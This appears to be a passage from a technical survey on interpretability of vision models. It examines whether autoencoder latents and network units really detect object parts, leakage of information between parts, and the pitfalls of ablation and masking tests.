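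The larger difficulty is that an attribute such as belly pattern combines a part with a texture. Painting stripes on the belly will activate both a latent for striped bellies and a latent for stripes in general. To tell them apart, one would have to paint the stripes on the wing and leave the belly plain. Klotz and colleagues found that three of the four images that best matched "upperparts colour: orange" showed birds that were orange underneath, so the latents had apparently represented the colour but not the part.

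Neither dataset removes a part from an object or puts one on a different object. A high score on synCUB is therefore good evidence that latents respond to a visible property of the bird, but weak evidence that they detect a part such as the belly. Changes of bill shape come closest to testing for parts, because they alter the shape of the part itself.

### Latents compared with part masks

Autoencoders trained on patch vectors allow a more direct test, for which *CFM* (2026) uses three scores. Locality measures how well a latent's map fits annotated regions, consistency measures whether the same latents fire on the same part in different images, and impurity measures how far a latent spreads over different parts. Several groups have since used these scores on PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with masks for 40 kinds of part.

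The results for standard autoencoders are mostly poor. Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, trained three of them on DINOv2's patch vectors and compared them with methods that learn a set of visual prototypes without labels. In the table, the IoU is an average over parts after assigning each latent or prototype to its main part. The last column is the share of part regions for which the most similar region in another image shows the same part. All figures are in per cent:

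| Method | IoU | Locality | Consistency | Same part retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 24.8 | 20.6 | 9.8 | 58.3 |
| PatchSAE | 25.0 | 24.7 | 4.4 | 48.6 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 20.5 | 18.0 | 8.1 | 41.2 |
| PIP-Net, label-free stage | 29.0 | 30.5 | 10.2 | 66.6 |
| ProtoQuant, label-free stage | 33.7 | 18.1 | 7.3 | 79.2 |
| DisParQ | 35.9 | 36.4 | 16.3 | 79.7 |

Pardyl and colleagues obtained 43.9 per cent from an artificial baseline that uses only which part labels tend to occur together, more than the Matryoshka autoencoder's 41.2 per cent. DisParQ, the best method on most of these measures, assigns every position to exactly one concept, as k-means did in 2015. Allowing several latents per position makes an autoencoder more flexible but does not seem to help it find parts.

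The comparison somewhat favours DisParQ because it works on a finer grid than the original patches and the test kept only the 16 strongest latents per image for PatchSAE and the Matryoshka autoencoder. Such choices affect the scores, which differ between studies. On the same dataset, *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2026) reports a locality of 32.2 and a consistency of 13.1 for PatchSAE, and a locality of 44.3 for *CFM*, compared with 22.9 in the study by Pardyl and colleagues. Benou and Riklin Raviv's own method links latents for image regions to latents for the whole image, then adjusts the region latents and the links in turn while keeping the whole-image latents fixed. It reached 49.1 for locality and 21.8 for consistency, the highest figures in either study, although its consistency is still low.

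Comparing latents with annotated masks can also miss latents that matter. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes latents in DINOv2 that fire everywhere except on a certain object, and finds that classification uses them. Such a latent carries information about the object but barely overlaps its mask.

Scores that need no annotations are not a safe substitute. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared several of them with a test in which a language model predicts a latent's activation on each patch from a written label. The paper also checked this test in a user study. The scores did not correlate with the test or with one another.

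Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the last convolutional stage of a network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. The autoencoder explained 99.8 per cent of the variance. Sharma picked out eight latents that seemed to correspond to structures such as cabin windows, landing gear and the struts between a biplane's wings, but none of them did so cleanly. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to the engines, and the 50 patches that activated it most strongly all came from Boeing 737s. The landing gear of a 737 may look different from that of other aircraft, or the vector at the landing gear may already contain information about the rest of the plane.

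## Features taken at one part that describe the whole object

Part masks can show where a unit or latent fires, but not what information its activation carries. For example, the landing-gear latent whose strongest patches all came from Boeing 737s may respond to the whole aircraft. Leakage means that features taken at one part contain information about other parts of the object.

Large receptive fields and attention can both cause leakage. In a vision transformer, the vector at a bird's beak can pick up the colour of the wings in the first layer and keep it until the last. The vector stays at the same place on the grid, so a heat map drawn from it will highlight the beak.

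### Early and late masking

One can restrict a classifier to a region either before or after the network has mixed information across the image. Let $x$ be the image and $m$ a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. Let $h$ be the layers that produce the final grid of vectors, and $g$ the step that averages the grid and computes the class scores. Early masking erases the pixels outside the region first, and late masking erases the vectors outside it afterwards:

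$$y_{\text{early}} = g(h(x \odot m)), \qquad y_{\text{late}} = g(h(x) \odot m'),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position and $m'$ is the mask at the resolution of the grid. If each vector described only its own patch, it would make little difference which one used.

It makes a large difference in practice, as Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, found when they tried to stop bird classifiers from using the background. They trained on CUB and tested on Waterbirds, which shows the same birds pasted onto other backgrounds. In the "frozen" versions, only the final classification layer was trainable. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. The table gives the accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent:

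| Network | No masking | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 66.0 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Vision transformer, frozen | 76.6 | 76.6 | 86.9 |
| ConvNeXt, all layers trained | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| Vision transformer, all layers trained | 68.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

Late masking did not help the frozen transformer, presumably because the vectors at positions on the bird already contained information about the background. For the frozen ConvNeXt, late masking worked almost as well as early masking, so its vectors seem to contain less information from outside their own patches. This advantage mostly disappeared when all the layers were trainable, so a convolutional network can apparently also learn to include information about the background in the vectors on the bird.

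### Part specificity

Most of the same group later asked whether information also leaks between the parts of one object. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, tested this with attributes that belong to known parts, such as "red legs" for birds or "smiling" for faces. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each object into parts with PDiscoFormer, and match these to named parts, using keypoints for birds and visual inspection for faces.
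2. Use a frozen network to compute one feature vector for each part of each photograph.
3. For each part, train a linear classifier that predicts the attributes of all the parts from that part's vector alone.
4. Compare how well the right part and the wrong parts predict an attribute.

For a named part $g$, let $K_g^+$ be the set of discovered parts that match it and $K_g^-$ the set of the others. Let $\text{mAP}_g^k$ be the mean average precision with which discovered part $k$ predicts the attributes of $g$. The part specificity is

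$$\text{PS}_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k \in K_g^+} \text{mAP}_g^k - \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k \in K_g^-} \text{mAP}_g^k,$$

and the final score is the average over the named parts. If features taken at the head predict head attributes with a precision of 0.40, and features from the other parts do so with an average of 0.38, the specificity of the head is 0.02.

A low score does not prove leakage. Many birds with a black head also have black wings, so features taken at the wing could often predict the head's colour without containing any information from the head. To account for such correlations, Aniraj and colleagues repeated the test with early masking. They gave each part its own copy of the class token and blocked attention between different parts in every layer, so no information could pass from the head to the wing. Any information about the head that remains in the wing features must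 come from real correlations (or from the shape of the mask, which PDiscoFormer computes from the whole image). The difference between the two scores therefore measures leakage.

The table gives the part specificity for five of the nine networks. MAE learned by filling in missing patches of photographs, and DenseSSL is a method designed to keep features local:

| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
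|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |

The evidence for leakage is strong on faces. In the seven networks tested both ways, scores were 4 to 15 times higher with early masking than with late masking. With late masking, features at the nose predict whether someone is smiling almost as well as features at the mouth.

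The result for birds is weaker. Averaged over the seven networks, the increase is closer to twofold than to the roughly threefold increase Aniraj and colleagues describe, and for MAE it is small. They suggest that the colours of a bird's parts are more strongly correlated with each other than attributes such as "wearing a hat" and "smiling" are, which would keep the score low even without leakage.

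Some of the gap between the early and late versions could also come from how they represent a part, since the late version averages the part's patch vectors while the early version uses the part's own class token. None of the networks learned from class labels, so the numbers do not directly apply to ordinary classifiers.

### Chest X-rays

Part specificity requires attributes that always belong to the same part, but an abnormality on an X-ray can appear in different places. Aniraj and colleagues therefore used a metric called most predictive part overlap for X-rays. For each image that showed a pathology, they found the part whose features gave the highest score for that pathology, and counted a success if this part overlapped the region that radiologists had marked.

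RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, had a success rate of 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. The effect varied by pathology. Early masking raised the rate from 0.40 to 0.90 for collapsed lungs but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 for lung lesions. However, all the scores for collapsed lungs are exact multiples of 0.1, which would be expected if only about ten images showed one, so the largest improvement may rest on very little data.

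In nearly half of the cases with late masking, the most predictive part did not touch the pathology. A doctor who saw only that part highlighted would look in the wrong place. But the score is hard to judge without a chance baseline, because a single shared pixel counts as an overlap and a large part could overlap the pathology just because of its size. Both versions of this test use parts from the same method, so comparing them is more informative than either score alone.

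### A second stage that processes parts separately

Aniraj and colleagues built a two-stage network to prevent leakage. The first stage uses a frozen transformer's features to find the parts. The second stage is another transformer, which processes the patches of each part separately. The network then predicts the attributes from these isolated features.

Separation requires hard masks, in which every patch belongs to exactly one part. But during training, hard masks give the first stage no signal that a part is too small, because the patches outside it have no effect on its prediction. A straight-through estimator solves this by using hard masks to compute the prediction and soft masks to calculate how the masks should change.

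Compared with the first stage alone, part specificity rose from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces. The masks also grew to cover whole parts. With leakage, a mask can shrink to a small patch of the head because the vectors there contain information about the rest of the head. A neat mask on one small region may therefore be a sign of leakage.

On X-rays, the overlap with the marked pathologies rose from 0.58 to 0.76. This is weaker evidence that isolation helps, because hard masks without the straight-through estimator isolate the parts just as strictly and reached only 0.56. Their parts often covered only the left lung, while those of the better version covered both lungs. Larger parts overlap a marked region more easily, which could explain some of the gain.

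The two-stage network is about half as fast, at 143 images per second compared with 310. Isolation also costs accuracy. The table gives the mean average precision for birds and faces and the AUC for X-rays, all multiplied by 100:

| Dataset | One stage | Second stage only | Both stages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 34.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Faces | 72.0 | 63.5 | 73.9 |
| X-rays | 87.6 | 81.0 | 88.4 |

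Adding the scores of the two stages gives the best accuracy, and Aniraj and colleagues conclude that one does not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. But the first stage has access to the whole image, so the combined prediction no longer depends only on isolated parts.

### Prototypes that depend on pixels outside their box

Leakage matters most when a method presents a part as the reason for a decision. ProtoPNet does this by highlighting a patch that resembles a stored training patch. This explanation relies on patches with similar vectors also looking similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) designed two experiments to show that they do not always look similar.

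In the first, they took a correctly classified bird whose head matched a head prototype. They added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, and adjusted it until the prototype matched the bird's stomach instead. The similarity was higher than before, and the network still classified the species correctly. The resulting explanation, "this stomach looks like that head", makes no sense to a person.

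The second experiment uses JPEG compression instead of deliberately designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species in CUB, then trained ProtoPNets on the dataset. When they tested the networks on uncompressed photographs of those species, accuracy and similarity to the best-matching prototype both dropped sharply. The networks had learned to use traces of compression, but the explanations showed ordinary patches of birds.

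The paper mostly presents examples rather than averages, so it shows that these failures can happen but gives less evidence of how often they do. The experiments also don't measure leakage between parts, because the noise was on the same patches whose similarity it changed, and compression alters the whole image.

A more direct test changes only the pixels outside the highlighted region. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the most strongly activated prototype for each CUB test image and drew a box around the top tenth of its similarity map. They searched for changes outside the box that would lower the similarity as much as possible. If the prototype depended only on what was in the box, these changes could not affect the similarity.

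The table gives the results in per cent for four prototype models built on the same convolutional network. "Box shift" is one minus the IoU of the boxes before and after the change:

| Model | Box shift | Similarity lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
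| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoPNet with extra training | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |

ProtoPNet's similarity fell by almost a quarter, although the pixels in the box stayed the same. When Sacha and colleagues replaced its underlying network with VGG16, similarity fell by only 7.0 per cent. They attribute the difference to VGG16's smaller receptive field. TesNet's similarity fell little on either network, probably because TesNet measures similarity differently.

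The last row shows their remedy. During training, they covered random rectangles of the photographs and penalised any difference between a prototype's similarity map on the full image and its map with everything outside the box removed. This removed most of the misalignment without reducing ordinary accuracy, though training took about 40 per cent longer.

These figures come from a search for the most damaging changes, so they indicate how far the surroundings can affect a prototype. The surroundings may contribute much less to its similarity in an ordinary photograph.

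### Attributes that survive the loss of their part

Concept bottleneck models predict the class from named attributes, so their explanations are even more specific. A reader who sees "black tail" among the reasons for a decision will assume that the model detected a black tail. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether the prediction of each attribute depends on the region that shows it.

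Raman and colleagues began with artificial images in which every position contains either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so a model can't improve its prediction for one shape by using the others. The networks learned to name the shapes perfectly. Yet when the researchers searched for the most damaging change outside a shape's own region, they could move its predicted probability by at least 0.4 on average, and by over 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks were more sensitive to these changes even when the number of parameters or the size of the receptive field stayed the same.

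A milder test can rank models in the opposite order from the worst-case test. In the milder test, covering a shape changed the seven-layer network's prediction for that shape by 0.500 on average, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.052. The network therefore depended almost entirely on the right region in this test, although its worst-case score was 1.000, the maximum. Concept embedding models, a newer variant, had a lower worst-case score (0.724), but covering the wrong shape changed their predictions nearly as much as covering the right one (0.355 against 0.380).

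On real photographs, even the milder test suggests a problem. For CUB, Raman and colleagues covered the area around one body part in black and measured how much each attribute's predicted probability changed:

| Model and dataset | Right region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free model, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embedding model, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |
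| Standard model, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

For birds, it hardly mattered which part was missing. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a tail after the black patch covered it. Raman and colleagues think the model inferred the colour from the head and body. They also prove that if attributes are strongly correlated in a dataset, a model can accurately predict one attribute using only the others, so high accuracy on "black tail" is no evidence that the model uses the tail.

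Both averages for birds are low partly because each bird has only a minority of the 112 attributes. If the model already predicts that an attribute is absent, covering a part can do little to change that prediction. Testing only the attributes that are present might show a larger difference between the regions.

One can also force a model to predict each attribute from the right position. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) assigns each of 293 bird attributes to one of 12 parts. A learned query for each part collects features from the grid, and the model predicts "white throat" using only the features that the throat query collected. With keypoints on about 27 training photographs, the queries reached roughly three quarters of the pointing accuracy they achieve with full annotation.

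But this is late masking, because the features come from a frozen DINOv3 that has already processed the whole image. The throat query may point at the throat and still collect information about the wings. Ramachandram also found that accuracy on bird species stayed within a point of the fully supervised model's, whether or not the queries pointed at the right parts. Ramachandram treats this as good news, since correct pointing barely lowers accuracy. The same result would also be expected if the vectors at every position described much of the bird.

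### Classifiers that encode each part alone

The strongest test of existing part-based classifiers comes from Tomczyk and colleagues, who took the regions that each classifier presents as its evidence and passed each region through the transformer without the other patches. They first did this with the original weights, then retrained the last layers under the same restriction. SOP, one of the models they tested, was designed to process groups of patches separately. The table gives the accuracy on CUB in per cent:

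| Model | Original | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, vision transformer | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 89.2 | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and Zhu and colleagues' model kept their original accuracy when the whole image counted as a single region, so the isolation procedure does not itself lower accuracy. But a network trained on whole photographs may do badly on fragments simply because they are unfamiliar, so the drop in accuracy is not an exact measure of how much the decision depends on leakage. Retraining reduces this problem. PDiscoFormer recovered most of its loss after retraining, but ProtoViT did not, partly because its regions cover only 16 per cent of the image. With larger regions, ProtoViT reached 44.8 per cent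 accuracy after retraining.

IsoPartFormer, the model that Tomczyk and colleagues propose, encodes parts separately from the start:

1. A part-discovery network divides the object into six parts without using annotations.
2. The patches of each part pass through the transformer alone, with positions measured from the part's own centre.
3. For each of the 15 pairs of parts, the last layers also process the two parts together.
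4. The model compares every part and every pair with a learned prototype for each class.

The score for class $c$ is then an exact sum,

$$z_c = \sum_k z_c^{(k)} + \sum_{u<v} z_c^{(u,v)},$$

where $z_c^{(k)}$ depends only on part $k$ and $z_c^{(u,v)}$ only on parts $u$ and $v$. Evidence that requires two parts appears in the explanation as evidence from that pair.

Tomczyk and colleagues tested the effect of isolation by replacing one part of a bird with the same part of a bird from the second most likely species. In a version of the model with ordinary attention, the features at the new part favoured the original species 86 per cent of the time, because they contained information from the rest of the original bird. With isolation, they favoured the original species 3 per cent of the time and the new species 65 per cent.

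The isolated model was moderately less accurate than the same model with ordinary attention, by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points on birds, aircraft and cars. Its best version reached 91.9 per cent on CUB, more than any of the original models in the table. Some of this lead comes from its larger transformer, but the version with a standard-sized one still reached 90.7 per cent. With the larger transformer, Zhu and colleagues' original model was more accurate than IsoPartFormer on aircraft and cars. IsoPartFormer also needs about 3.5 times as much computation as a plain classifier with the same transformer, mostly to find the object and its parts.

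The guarantee holds only once the parts are fixed, because the step that finds them uses the whole image. A part's outline could therefore, in principle, reveal the species even if its pixels did not. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by replacing all the pixels with a uniform colour while keeping the outlines. The accuracy of the single-part scores fell to 0.7 per cent, close to the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing.

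Changing the background is a bigger problem. The score for each part depends only on the pixels in that part, but the background can affect which pixels the system assigns to it. When the researchers swapped in the background of another photograph but kept the original parts, no prediction changed. When they let the system find the parts again, 21.5 per cent of the predictions changed, slightly more than the 18.5 per cent for the version with ordinary attention.

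### When context is legitimate evidence

Using information from the rest of the object is arguably not a fault. People use context too, and Aniraj and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper that early computer vision systems modelled it deliberately. A half-hidden wheel is easier to recognise on a car, and if a branch hides a bird's tail, its body is a sensible guide to the tail's colour. The drop from 72.0 to 63.5 on faces also means that the rest of the face contains useful information about individual attributes.

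The reply is sound if the claim is only that the classifier gets the answer right, and if the photographs it is used on have the same correlations as its training photographs. The reply also partly justifies the label "wheel detector". A unit that fires at wheels because of the bodywork around them can still have excellent coverage and exclusivity on street photographs, and would work well for locating wheels there.

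Such a feature fails as an explanation when the part is supposed to be the reason for the prediction. A model that predicts "black tail" from the head has not found a black tail, and checking that the tail in the photograph is black does not confirm how the model reached its answer. Raman and colleagues similarly argue that context can make attribute predictions more accurate, but that the predictions then no longer reflect the presence of the attribute itself. The difference shows when the usual correlation between parts fails, as when a concept bottleneck model listed the blue jay's yellow crown as blue.

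A model can use context without this problem if its explanation identifies the context, as IsoPartFormer's does for pairs of parts. A two-stage network could likewise report how much of each score came from the isolated part and how much from the stage with access to the whole image.

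## Removing units and parts to see whether the class score depends on them

A network can have a unit that detects wheels very accurately but has no effect on the car score. To test whether the score depends on the detector, researchers can remove the unit, by setting its whole activation map to zero and running the later layers as usual, or remove the part, by altering the pixels that show it.

Both tests use the same measure. Let $s_i$ be the score of the correct class on image $i$, and $s_i^j$ the score after removing $j$, which is either a unit or a part. The mean drop over a set of images $I$ is

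$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} (s_i - s_i^j).$$

If three photographs have car scores of 70, 80 and 60, and removing the wheel unit changes them to 60, 80 and 40, the mean drop is (10 + 0 + 20) / 3 = 10.

Zeroing a unit measures how much the class score depends on that unit, but the unit may respond to something other than wheels. To measure how much the score depends on wheels, researchers can erase them from the photograph, though the resulting change may come through other units. Claiming that the classifier labels a photograph as a car because of its wheel detector requires both effects, along with evidence that the unit affects the score because it responds to wheels.

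### Nine units out of 256

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues zeroed each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of their main AlexNet and calculated the mean drop in class score for each of 16 object classes. They counted a unit as important for a class if its drop was more than twice the standard deviation of all 256 drops. Seven units were important for cars, and the average across the 16 classes was 9.

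The rule would label some units important even if the data were only noise. In a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about 2.3 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations above the centre, which is 6 units out of 256. Removing units in groups gives stronger evidence. Removing all the important units for a class lowered the mean score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while removing all the others, about 247 units, lowered it by 28.8. That is about 5.4 points per important unit and 0.12 per other unit. The two drops add up to more than the original score, so they aren't shares of it.

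Human judges looked at the ten images of a class that activated each unit most strongly. On average, they classed 40 per cent of the important units as part detectors, compared with 7 per cent of all units. Of the important units, another 30 per cent responded to other things, mostly fragments or groups of parts, and 4 per cent responded to background. The judges saw nothing consistent in 18 per cent.

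Some of the difference between 40 and 7 per cent is expected, because a unit that hardly fires on cars can't affect the car score much, and its ten strongest car images are unlikely to have anything in common. Comparing only units with a consistent response is fairer. Part detectors make up 35 per cent of those units in the whole layer (7 of 7 + 3 + 10) and 54 per cent of those among the important units (40 of 40 + 4 + 30). They are still overrepresented, but by much less than in the original comparison.

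### Large effects on single classes

Averaging over all classes can hide what a unit does. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) took an AlexNet trained on scenes and removed a unit that responds to beds. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it fell by 23 per cent for youth hostels and by 15 per cent for bedrooms. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, they removed a unit that responds to wheels, and accuracy fell most for three classes in which wheels are an important part.

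The accuracy drop for the worst-hit class is always somewhat exaggerated, because it is the largest of hundreds of noisy measurements. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so one photograph changes a class's accuracy by 2 points. But Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, which are subject to the same noise, and the largest drops were smaller. They then removed units one at a time, always choosing the one that most damaged a given class. Removing ten units this way lowered the class's accuracy by more than 40 per cent, whereas removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

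Whether class information is concentrated in a few units also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the last convolutional layer's units at each training step, the information spread over many units. Removing any one unit harmed classification much less, and fewer units matched a named concept.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, ran a larger version of the test on a VGG16 trained on scenes, whose last convolutional layer has 512 units. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training photographs, then tested groups of units on new photographs. The table gives the results for ski resorts in per cent. The middle column is the accuracy in telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with both sides weighted equally:

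| Units in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0 | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 0.27 |

Other classes showed the same pattern as ski resorts. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The class decision therefore depends on a small group of units that is nearly sufficient by itself.

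These results are weaker evidence about parts, because the four most important units for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree, and the layer matched 51 kinds of object but only 22 kinds of part. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tend to fit named concepts better than units important to only one class or none.

### When a unit matters for something other than its label

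Removing the snow unit shows that the decision depends on the unit, but not that the decision depends on snow. The unit could respond to any large white area, in which case removing it would do the same damage. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit in the ImageNet network that responds to trade signs on a white background. Without it, the network became much worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, which have little in common except lettering on a plain surface.

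The label and the removal test also cover different activations. Bau and colleagues labelled each unit by where its activation is in the top 1 per cent, but zeroing the unit also deletes the other 99 per cent. We can calculate how much this matters in a network that simply adds up the activations in each map. Suppose a wheel unit's activations on a photograph of a car total 20, with 6 from the wheels and 14 from weak activations across the bodywork and the road. If the unit's weight for "car" is 0.5, removing it lowers the car score by 10 points, but only 3 of them come from the wheels. Zeroing the map first at the wheels and then everywhere else would show how much each contributes.

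### Blacking out parts

For the second test, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used the PASCAL-Part masks to blank out one part at a time. They subtracted the average training image and then set the part's pixels to zero, so the region took on an average colour rather than black.

The most important parts were the doors and wheels for cars, the windows for buses, and the torso for horses and cows. For bicycles, only the wheel mattered. The most important bicycle units all responded to the wheel too, so the two removal tests agree, which is better evidence than either gives alone. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that wheels matter less for buses because they are often hidden in the photographs, so learning to detect them helps the network less.

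Across the annotated parts, the mean drop in class score from blacking out a part correlated at 0.65 with how well the best set of units detects that part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took this as support for the idea that networks learn detectors for the parts that help recognition. But the mean drop correlated more strongly, at 0.87, with the part's size relative to the object, and size also correlates with the detection score (0.7).

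Size could produce the first correlation by itself. Blacking out a horse's torso removes much more of the image than blacking out an ear, so the score falls further even if the network has no particular interest in torsos. The detection test also favours large parts. The standard formula for the correlation that remains after allowing for size gives

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.87 \times 0.70}{\sqrt{(1-0.87^2)(1-0.70^2)}} \approx 0.12.$$

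The published correlations are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.24. So among parts of similar size, those that matter more for the class score are detected only slightly better, if at all.

This calculation may overcorrect for size. Large parts may be more useful to a classifier because they are visible from further away, and their size would then be one reason the classifier learns to detect them. The best evidence for the original idea comes from exceptions such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, which are fairly small but matter a lot to the class score and have good detectors. Blacking out a patch of the same area elsewhere on the object would be a more direct control for size.

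### What a blank region leaves behind

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that blanking out a part leaves its outline visible, which may still help the network. A round blank where a wheel should be is a good clue to a wheel, so the drop in the class score can understate how much the score depends on the wheel.

It can also be too large, because photographs with blank regions are unlike anything in the training set. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) measured this by removing squares of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs. Once a quarter of the image was black, a ResNet-50's predictions had little to do with what was left. The network classified a partly blacked-out photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, an example reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). It made such mistakes whether the missing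 squares were the most important ones, the least important ones or a random selection. Removing a larger part leaves a larger blank, which adds to the problem with size.

Vision transformers allow cleaner removal because the vectors of the missing patches can be left out altogether. In the same study, a small transformer tested this way usually kept its answer or changed it to a reasonable one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends the method for this reason. However, the remaining vectors still encode their positions, so the network could use the shape of the gap, though only at the resolution of the patches.

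Another option is to retrain the classifier on images with missing regions. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) notes that retraining separates a region's importance from the effect of unfamiliar images, but that the shape of the deleted region can still reveal the class. Retraining also means testing a different network. If the retrained network recognises cars without wheels, wheels are not needed for the task, but the original network may still have depended on them.

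*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids testing networks on unfamiliar images by using synthetic birds designed for part removal. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and a graphics program can draw the same bird without its beak. The training set includes birds with missing parts, each labelled with every species that matches its remaining parts. However, this training teaches a network to handle missing parts, which an ordinary classifier has not learned to do.

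### Filling the gap with a generated image

An image generator can replace a car's wheels with something plausible instead of a blank. The photograph then looks normal, but the new content can also change the score. If the generator replaces the wheels with grass, the car score may fall because the wheels are missing or because of the grass.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a generator to repaint the regions that supposedly matter most and tries to move the prediction to the classifier's second choice. It repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds an object of the second class. Edits can also alter several properties at once. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), one edit to a portrait changed the hair colour, gender and makeup.

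One can at least check where an edit changed the image. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a segmentation model to mark the intended region, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside. This would catch an edit that repaints the whole car while removing its wheels, but it wouldn't show whether the grass that replaced the wheels affected the score, because the grass is inside the region. To test that, one could fill the gap with different things, such as grass, tarmac and a wooden block, and see whether the score falls by about the same amount each time.

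### Redundancy

A classifier can depend on wheels even if removing them changes nothing. Suppose that a photograph of a car produces a wheel signal of 5 and a window signal of 5. The table shows how much the car score would fall under three ways of combining the signals:

| Car score | Full score | Wheel removed | Window removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
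| Larger of the two | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Smaller of the two | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the class score equals the larger of the two parts' signals, someone who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. If it equals the smaller signal, each part would seem responsible for the entire score. Only removing both parts together distinguishes these cases from a score that adds the two signals.

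Redundancy of this kind is common in photographs. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid and searched for the smallest sets of squares that still give a confident prediction when the rest is masked. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) ran a similar search on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. When sets could share at most one square, about 30 per cent of the photographs had more than one set that kept at least 90 per cent of the original confidence. Blacking out one of the sets in such a photograph may well leave the prediction unchanged.

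Networks are also redundant internally. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied MambaVision, a recent design that combines attention with a second way of passing information between image positions. They removed whole blocks, which are much larger than units, by replacing each block's output with its average over a set of images. Removing a single block lowered ImageNet accuracy by an average of only 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points, depending on model size. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone.

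Kousar and Zia also introduced a control that would suit tests of single units. Removing a block changes the values passed to later layers, and any change of that size might do damage. So they also tested the same change with its values shuffled between channels, which preserves its size but not its content. In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled change did almost exactly as much damage as the real removal, so the small drops from removing single blocks mostly did not reflect what the blocks compute. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, removing a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled change.

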